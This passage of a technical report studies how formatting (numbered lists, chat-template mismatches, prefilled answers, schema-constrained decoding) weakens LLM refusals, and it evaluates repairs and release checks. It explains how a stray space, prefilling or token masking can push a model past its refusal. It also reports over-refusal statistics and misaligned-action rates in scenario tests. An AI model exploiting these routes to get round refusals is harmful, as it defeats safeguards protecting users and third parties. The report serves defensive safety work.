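For lists, ordinary safety examples did almost as well as SafeStyle, so rewriting them to match the format helped this model very little. For poems and legal documents, only the matched examples brought the rate below its starting point. Ordinary safety data may already contain requests that resemble list requests, which would explain the difference, but the study didn't test this. Matching helped somewhat more with lists in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where the rate ended 4.4 points above its starting value with ordinary examples and 0.7 points below it with SafeStyle.

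SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary safety examples was also small on Dolly, a dataset with many styles. Tuning Llama on Dolly with no defence raised the ASR by 41.6 points. Tuning with ordinary safety examples lowered it by 3.7 points, and tuning with SafeStyle lowered it by 4.5, so most of the benefit came from including safety examples at all.

SafeStyle had the best safety result in 23 of 24 combinations of model and tuning data. Its average rank for answer quality was 3.8 among seven approaches, close to the 3.5 for tuning with no defence. In list tuning, adding more than 50 safety examples lowered the ASR further but made the answers worse. The quality test used ordinary instructions, and the study reports no test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A team using the method should therefore add such requests in the same format, with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't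 learn to refuse every list request that contains an alarming word.

### Limiting changes to the first few tokens

To protect the opening of a refusal during further tuning, Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that makes the first few tokens harder to change. At each position t, it replaces the usual loss with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)])

Here π is the model during tuning, π₀ is the model before tuning, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The number βₜ sets how firmly the loss holds position t in place. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by a weight:

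wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ log [π/π₀])

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as a token becomes more probable than it was before tuning. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If tuning has made a token ten times as probable, its weight is 2/(1 + 10^β), which is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training therefore nearly stops on tokens two to five but continues almost normally on the body of the answer.

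The original results are from the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training it to summarise dialogues raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4% with the usual loss, but only to 3.2% with the new one. The new loss reduced the summary score slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1, and reduced accuracy on school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The comparison by Xiao and colleagues adds newer models and shows a difficulty specific to formatting. A numbered list begins within the first few tokens, so a firm that trains a model to write such lists is trying to change the same tokens that the loss protects. List tuning raised Llama's win rate, a measure of answer quality, by 8.6 points with no defence but by only 2.9 with the early-token limits. In one case, the limits made safety much worse. When Gemma-3-12B was trained on Shakespearean English, its attack success rate rose by 26.7 points with the limits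 and by 16.0 without them. The limits make more sense for teaching a model new material than for teaching it a new layout.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also trained a model to refuse after it had begun a harmful answer. Each example contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then learns to continue with the refusal. In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The full loss is

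0.2 × average[−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × average[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first part scores only the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful beginning. The second part uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, to preserve its normal behaviour.

Training on 256 such examples cut the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. The model's win rate on ordinary requests dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. This training is meant to lower the probability of a harmful continuation once a list has begun, which ordinary refusal training can leave high. A developer could adapt it to lists by using harmful beginnings that break off after a list number or a first item.

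Recovery training doesn't always work on a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, with fixed refusal sentences as the safe answers. Switching to recovery examples cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 15.7% for Mistral-7B, but raised it from 49.3% to 64.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.9% to 77.4% for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increases to the unsafe text placed before the refusal. Qi and colleagues had started from a chat model that already refused reliably, so recovery training is probably safer as an addition to ordinary refusal training than as a replacement.

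Training on recovery examples also doesn't remove the effect of a request's grammar. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 9B with this training and found that the gap between commands and the most successful other grammatical form shrank only from 25 to 19 percentage points. One plausible reason is that recovery examples vary how the answer begins but not how the request is phrased.

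Circuit breakers, which train a model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful content, had a similar limit. Klerings and colleagues found that harmful requests phrased as commands reliably triggered the scrambling, while those in other grammatical forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. The models also refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones more often.

### Varying the harmful requests

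Varying the requests in the safety data addresses that gap directly. To see how varied existing data is, Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each English prompt in the post-training data of three open model families. Commands made up a high share of prompts in Olmo 3's data, 59% and 81% in the two stages for Apertus, and between 60% and 82% in the three stages for Tulu 3. At least 96% of the sentences were in the active voice.

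The safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data were more balanced than the rest, yet both model families still had the weakness. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the bias in the remaining data was too strong. If the same is true of formats, a model trained to refuse harmful list requests could still answer them because the rest of its data contains many harmless list examples. The audit counted only questions, commands and voice, so it doesn't show how common requests for lists or tables are among the safety prompts.

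They then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of Tulu 3's SFT data. In two runs, safety examples made up 1% of the training data. One of these used only harmful commands, and the other used the same prompts in varied grammatical forms. A third run had no safety examples. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
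|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Retraining cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85%, for conditionals, to 23%, for plain commands. Klerings and colleagues describe the worst case as falling to 8%, but that is the retrained model's rate for conditionals. The improvement is still large, though plain commands, the most common way of making a request, went from no successful attacks to almost one in four.

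They suggest two reasons for the rise. The varied set contained fewer harmful commands, and most of the harmless data still consisted of commands that the model should obey. A developer could avoid the first problem by adding the new forms without removing the old ones. That would increase the share of safety data, which Klerings and colleagues had cut from 10% to 1% because this kind of training made over-refusal worse. The two kinds of safety data led to similar scores for mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge, but the experiment has no over-refusal figures for the retrained models.

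The model that Klerings and colleagues used to rephrase harmful prompts sometimes refused, and they dropped any training prompt it had not rephrased after five tries. The dropped prompts may well be the most dangerous ones, so a developer who uses a model to turn harmful requests into list requests should check which subjects are missing from the resulting training data.

A developer can train a model to respond to two versions of a request in the same way, without writing a refusal for each. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) does this with 100 harmful requests and their jailbreak versions. A teacher model receives the direct request and refuses it, while a student model receives the disguised version and learns to match the teacher. For formatting, the teacher could receive the prose request and the student the list request. The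 method relies on the teacher refusing the direct version, so it can't fix harmful requests that the model already answers in prose.

### Changing the words of the refusal

All of these repairs can make a model too cautious, and the wording of the refusals affects how cautious it becomes. *Refuse without Refusal* trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the safety answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two test sets in each column.

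| Safety answers in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| The same, with 15 different statements | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Rationale, then refusal statement | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

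Training on refusals that opened with a stock apology made the model refuse most of the harmless lookalikes. Varying the apology's wording or moving it to the end reduced these refusals, but leaving it out reduced them more. Rationales that named the requested action worked best, presumably because they taught the model what made each request dangerous, though the model also gave a few more harmful answers. On four benchmarks that include disguised requests, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both the apology and the rationale. For Llama, harmful answers averaged 20% with rationales alone and 21% with both.

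The over-refusal rates are far higher than is normal for a finished chat model, because a fifth of the training examples were refusals and the judge also counted partial refusals. The ranking of the answer styles is therefore more useful than the rates.

A developer also has to weigh the two kinds of error by how often each occurs. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless but sound dangerous. A repair that lowers the ASR by 8 percentage points prevents eight harmful answers. If it also raises the refusal rate for the harmless requests that sound dangerous by 5 points, the model refuses 50 more of them. That may be a good trade if the eight answers could help someone make a weapon, but a poor one if they are rude jokes.

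Refusals that address the specific request may also last longer through further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to lose because it is almost the same for every request. In their test, a stock refusal produced a gradient of 58.6, close to the 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and far above the 7.3 for answers written for the specific request.

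To get such answers, they asked an instruction-tuned model to analyse how and why each request was harmful. They trained base models on the results, then tuned them again on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after that second round.

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Specific answers, before | Specific answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
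| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on specific answers were safer at both points, but they still lost much of their protection. For Qwen, the rate rose more with specific answers (30 points) than with stock refusals (26), and for Mistral the rises were similar. Only Llama clearly kept its refusals better with specific answers. When Zhang and colleagues counted just the Llama answers with usable harmful detail, the gap between the two methods before the second round was small, 20.8% against 23.5%. They found similar over-refusal for both kinds of answer, unlike *Refuse without Refusal*, so the benefit reported there may depend on the training data or on how the explanations are written.

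Specific answers may also help with formatting because they begin in many different ways, so a refusal no longer depends on one opening that a list number can displace. Neither study tested whether this variety makes refusals hold when a user asks for a list.

### Starting in pretraining

If refusals are weak because the model learns them late, a developer could teach them earlier. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Models that never received it were trained only on safe pages.

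With ordinary sampling, the models that started receiving safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest. Starting at 20% also gave the strongest protection after later tuning on mathematics. The models that never received the material were the least safe straight after pretraining, so removing dangerous text was not enough. Models that started earlier also received more material in total, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate, but more material didn't always make a model safer.

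Average scores on general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, with no sign that the safety material reduced ability. The models that received the material early also refused slightly fewer ordinary requests. However, the comparison group had trained only on safe pages. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a safety-pretrained model kept its refusals better than a conventional model of the same size but was much less capable.

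Shang and colleagues tried to get the benefit without that cost, and without repeating pretraining. A conventional student model writes answers to prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and the safety-pretrained teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces

Σₗ KL(pₗ ‖ qₗ)

where pₗ and qₗ are the student's and teacher's predictions at position l of the student's answer. After later tuning on mathematics, the ASR of the student rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model with ordinary safety training. The student averaged 48.2% on ability tests and the teacher 27.4%. But this method trains only on answers the student writes, so a student that rarely begins a harmful list gets little practice at stopping one. A developer worried about lists would need to include prompts that make it start them.

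Pretraining documents about AI systems can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems acting well to the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without the documents. A difference remained after identical post-training, and scores on capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit and takes much less compute than starting again.

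None of these three studies reports a test of refusals across output formats. Shang and colleagues used standard sets of harmful requests, as did Sam and colleagues, who also added machine-optimised suffixes. Tice and colleagues gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, so their result concerns an AI system's choices, not refusals. They varied the order of the options and small details such as the answer label, but the model always had to pick one of the two. Pretraining may produce refusals that hold across formats, since it can link danger with many kinds of text, but that is still a conjecture.

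### Do the repairs cover new formats?

The grammar experiment gives the clearest evidence on whether refusal training transfers to forms missing from the safety data. Training on harmful commands alone cut the success rate of attacks phrased as declarative requests from 27% to 5%, even though the safety data contained no declaratives. The same training barely helped with conditionals, where the rate fell from 90% to 85%. Success on one unseen form is therefore weak evidence of success on another. The run with varied forms doesn't test this transfer, because its safety data included every form in the test.

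Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle protects against styles absent from training. They tuned Llama on legal documents or news stories and averaged the change in ASR over six styles. With legal documents, the average change was −1.5 points for SafeStyle and −0.9 for ordinary safety examples. But the six styles include the one used in training. Using the main results to take it out gives

(6 × average change − change for the trained style) / 5

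For the legal model, this is −0.1 points with SafeStyle and −3.0 with ordinary examples. For the news model, it is −0.3 and −2.1. By this calculation, ordinary safety examples protected unseen styles slightly better, perhaps because they are more varied.

The calculation may mix results that aren't comparable. It also implies that tuning on news stories with no defence made the model about 5 points safer on the other five styles, which is hard to reconcile with the harm tuning did to safety elsewhere in the study. The most cautious conclusion is that SafeStyle works for the styles it includes, but its effect on other styles is unknown.

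The consistency-training study tested new harmful requests, but in the same jailbreak format as its training data. Even the Vicuna copy trained to handle a leading space was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks. None of the repairs described here has yet been convincingly tested on a range of unseen output formats.

### When to stop adding formats

A team can run that test itself by keeping some formats out of training. It first lists the formats its users ask for, such as numbered lists, tables, code, emails and FAQ pages. It then groups similar formats, since a model trained on numbered lists has effectively seen bullet points, and assigns each group at random to training or to a held-out set. The team writes safety examples and chooses settings using the training formats, and tests the model on the held-out formats only when it thinks the model is ready.

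The number of held-out formats matters as much as the number of requests. If a share q of all the formats users might choose still breaks refusals, the chance that m randomly chosen formats all look safe is

(1 − q)ᵐ

A model that fails on 30% of formats would still pass on all three held-out formats about a third of the time. Testing on nine lowers that chance to 4%. To rule out failure on 10% of formats with similar confidence, a team would need 29 held-out formats.

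For each held-out format, the team compares the ASR with that of the same requests in prose. A reasonable rule is to stop when four conditions hold:

- The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for ASR inflation is below 2 percentage points in every held-out format.
- The ASR itself is below a limit set in advance, in prose and in every other format, including those that were safe before the repair.
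- The model refuses no more than an agreed share of harmless lookalikes in any format.
- The model still does its intended task well enough.

The second condition would have caught the rise to 23% for plain commands, which a comparison between forms could miss. The team chooses the limits, and a model that handles questions about dangerous chemistry needs stricter ones than a recipe assistant. Testing the first condition takes a lot of data. If 4% of pairs disagree and the format has no effect, the test needs about 1,600 pairs per format for roughly an 80% chance that all nine formats pass. The same prose answers can be the comparison for all nine formats, so the harmful half of the test needs about 16,000 answers.

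If the model fails on a held-out format, the team can add that format to the training data, but it must then draw a new one for the next test. Otherwise the held-out set gradually becomes a second training set. If refusals improve over two rounds in the trained formats but not in the fresh ones, the model is learning to refuse one format at a time. More examples would then protect only the formats they contain, so the team would have to give up on this approach and either restrict which formats the product accepts or check the answers separately.

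## Leaving room for a refusal in templates and fixed output formats

A firm that can't retrain its model still controls the text around each request, the output format its software requires and how that software handles a refusal. A mistake in any of these can stop a well-trained model from refusing, but most of these mistakes are much easier to fix than the model itself.

### Comparing templates token by token

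The serving software should use exactly the template from the model's training. Comparing the two by eye is unreliable, because texts that look the same can consist of different tokens. Suppose a user writes "Name a healthy snack." and a plain-text template adds the label "Assistant:" after it. With a simplified tokenizer, one trailing space has this effect:

| | Last tokens of the prompt | First token of the answer | Finished text |
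|---|---|---|---|
| Training template | "Assistant", ":" | " An" | Assistant: An apple |
| Served template | "Assistant", ":", " " | "An" | Assistant: An apple |

The finished text is identical, but the second prompt ends in a lone space, the token that made Vicuna start numbered lists. An engineer can catch the difference by running the same message through the training code and the serving code and comparing the two lists of token IDs, which should match exactly.

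The comparison should use the tokens that reach the model. Serving software sometimes adds a second start-of-text token or splits a turn marker into ordinary characters, and neither error shows up in the template file. The test messages should include conversations with and without a system prompt, with several turns, and with reasoning on and off, since templates often treat these cases differently. Because the process isn't random, even one mismatch counts as a failure.

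A firm that uses a commercial interface usually can't make this comparison, because the provider adds the template. Providers can prevent some mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* warned that the interface would return an error if a developer started the answer with text that ended in a space.

### Who writes the start of the answer

Prefilling means supplying the start of a model's answer. Developers have used it to skip introductions or to force a format such as JSON, but it also bypasses the first few tokens, where refusal training has most of its effect.

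Providers now differ on whether to allow prefilling. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards return an error if the caller prefills the final answer, while earlier models still accept it. Anthropic says better instruction following has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a test feature that forces the answer to begin with the caller's text, and a related setting for supplying the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud describes a similar mode in documentation updated in August 2026. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill answers without a provider's permission.

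A firm that needs prefilling should prevent users from controlling the supplied text and test refusals with that text in place. For developers who only want a fixed format, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer follow a schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of the answer's form, such as the fields a JSON object must contain.

### How a schema can rule out a refusal

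Software can enforce a schema through constrained decoding. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in A. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the schema accepts only a numbered or bulleted list:

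| First token | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (start of a refusal) | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Sorry" (start of a refusal) | 0.15 | 0 |
| "1" | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "-" | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Suppose a model gives refusals 95% of the probability for its first token, but the output format allows only tokens that start a list. Masking removes the refusals and scales the remaining 5% up to 100%, so each allowed token becomes 20 times as likely. The answer then always starts as a list, and readers can't tell from it how unlikely a list was.

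Training can weaken a formatting habit because the habit is part of the model's token probabilities, p(t), but it can't overcome masking, which is applied after the model computes p(t). An engineer can find out which one is responsible by repeating the request with the same prompt and the mask switched off. If the model now refuses, the schema caused the problem. If it still writes the list, the cause is in the prompt or the model.

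Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out when masking is harmless. If the schema permits the correct answer Y, and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, then

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to Y. No Zₜ can exceed 1, so masking never makes the correct answer less likely if the schema allows it. If the schema excludes the correct answer, its probability is 0. The study's tests use mathematics and letter puzzles, but the algebra also applies to harmful requests, for which the correct answer is a refusal.

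A schema needs a place for a refusal. The model could technically use a free-text field, for example by writing "I can't help with that" as the first item of a list, but it would have to do so after starting the list, when refusals are rare. A safer design is an object that contains either the requested steps or a refusal.

Adding a refusal option to the output format doesn't automatically preserve the original refusal rate. If both options start with a brace, the mask forces a brace as the first token, and the outcome depends on what the model chooses next. A model that would refuse 95% of the time without the mask might then pick the refusal option only 30% of the time. Explaining the refusal option in the prompt may raise that rate, but only testing can show by how much.

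### Refusals in the providers' interfaces

Anthropic and OpenAI let a refusal bypass the output schema. In Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response has the stop reason "refusal". The schema also doesn't constrain the model's separate reasoning, so the model can consider the request before writing JSON. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate refusal field in one interface and a refusal item in another. OpenAI introduced the field in 2024, with *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, so that software could detect refusals without searching the text for apologies.

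A separate place for refusals doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse as often as it would in prose. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the format, so the model's input changes when a schema is used. Nguyen and colleagues found that differences in prompts and output formats explained most of the apparent loss of accuracy from constrained decoding. Whether the same holds for refusals is unknown, so a firm should test harmful requests both with and without the schema.

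Even with harmless input, a fixed schema can lead a model to invent values. OpenAI warns that this may happen when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence instead. OpenAI's schemas must require every field, but a field can accept null, which in JSON means "no value". A schema can also allow a choice between two kinds of object, but only inside a field, not at the top level.

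Null is a poor way to record a refusal. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of data extraction from PDFs, distinguishes a null from a missing field. A null is correct where the document has no value, while a missing field means the model left something out. If null could also mean a refusal, software couldn't distinguish "the document has no phone number" from "the model declined to look for one". A status field with the value "refused" avoids the confusion.

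Some schemas cause refusals. Anthropic says that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A firm that saw only the overall refusal rate might blame the subject of the request instead of the field.

The firm's software also has to detect refusals. Anthropic points out that refusals arrive as successful responses, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss them. Software might also treat a refusal as broken JSON and resend the request, and each retry gives the model another chance to comply.

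Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional feature that retries a request with a different model after a safety classifier declines it. If the classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the second model continues from the first model's partial text instead of writing its own opening. A safety test should therefore cover both the main model and the fallback, and record which of them answered.

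### When the model has to pick a label

Classification leaves even less room for a refusal. Google's *Structured output* lists sorting text into predefined categories as one use of its schemas, and a model strictly limited to those categories cannot refuse unless one of them represents a refusal.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how fixed output formats affect over-refusal. They asked 16 open models how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would classify a text. Some prompts allowed a free answer, some asked for only the label, and some also told the model it had to pick one of the options. They set these limits only through instructions, without masking any output tokens, so the models could still refuse.

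The table shows how often the five models highlighted in the study refused when asked to judge whether a text was offensive. The last column is calculated from the study's overall rates and its number of prompts of each kind.

| Model | Free answer | Label-only and forced-choice prompts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.3% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.6% | 8.2% |
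| Qwen1.5-32B | 52.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.7% | 0.2% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when they can answer freely. That fits the last three models, but the calculation implies that both Llama-2 models refused less when they could answer freely. On a logic task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, the other 14 models refused less than 0.5% of the time in every format.

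Their regression, which combines all tasks and models, suggests that the wording of the question also matters. With the label-only and forced-choice prompts, the odds of a refusal were 14% to 23% of the odds with the first free-answer prompt. Adding to the label-only instruction that the model had to pick an option made almost no difference. But a differently worded free-answer prompt also reduced the odds to 19% of those with the first, about as much as the restricted formats did.

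The scoring may explain some of this, because some of the apparent refusals may have been ordinary answers. The study counted any answer that began with "No," as a refusal, and two of the three free-answer prompts had the form "Would a … person classify …?", which a model could naturally answer with "No". The third, which had a different form, was the one with the low odds.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. Reducing refusals of harmless requests is an improvement, but a restricted format may also prevent justified refusals, as the single-letter instruction did in the 2026 study by Epifantsev and colleagues. A firm can add a label such as "cannot answer" and test whether the model uses it for the right requests.

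### Checking the answer separately

An output check screens a finished answer before the user sees it. To keep the format from affecting the verdict, software can turn lists, tables and JSON into plain sentences before giving them to a classifier along with the user's request. Such a check can stop a harmful list whether it resulted from a stray space, a user's instruction or a schema with no refusal option. Engineers can test the check by putting the same content into several layouts and confirming that the verdict stays the same.

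Checking that JSON is valid doesn't show whether its content is safe, just as it doesn't show whether the content is accurate. In one part of *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues found that 90% of the outputs were valid JSON but only 12.5% of the content passed.

Output checks have weaknesses too. A guard model may miss harm that follows an apology, and turning a table into sentences can lose the link between a row and its heading. A classifier can't assess a lone "B" without the question. Checking each answer separately won't catch a harmful request that a user has split into several harmless-looking ones. Some filters cover only a few subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and says they sometimes block legitimate requests.

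Anthropic tells developers to discard a partial answer if a refusal arrives midway, but the user may already have read the text as it appeared. Developers can prevent this by holding back the text until the check finishes, though this delays the response.

A check also protects less than its overall accuracy suggests if it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and the check catches 90% of harmful answers in a general test. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of harmful requests get through. If the check catches only half of this model's harmful answers, 2.5% get through. The firm should therefore measure the check on its own model's failures.

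### A release checklist

If the help-desk firm's first build fails every check below and a corrected build passes, the firm should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, the template or the schema.

| Check | Failing build | Passing build |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The served prompt has one extra token, a trailing space | The token numbers match the training template in every test conversation |
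| Start of the answer | The software supplies "1." | The model chooses its own first token |
| Schema | The only permitted output is a list of steps | The schema includes a "refused" status, or the provider returns refusals separately |
| Handling a refusal | The software treats it as broken JSON and retries five times | The software logs it, shows it to the user and stops |
| Harmful requests | The model refuses 95% in prose and 60% with the schema | The model refuses 95% in prose and 94% with the schema, within a limit set in advance |
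| Harmless requests | The model refuses ordinary questions that contain an alarming word | Over-refusal stays below its own limit in both formats |
| Output check | The verdict changes when a paragraph becomes a table | The verdict is the same in every layout tested |
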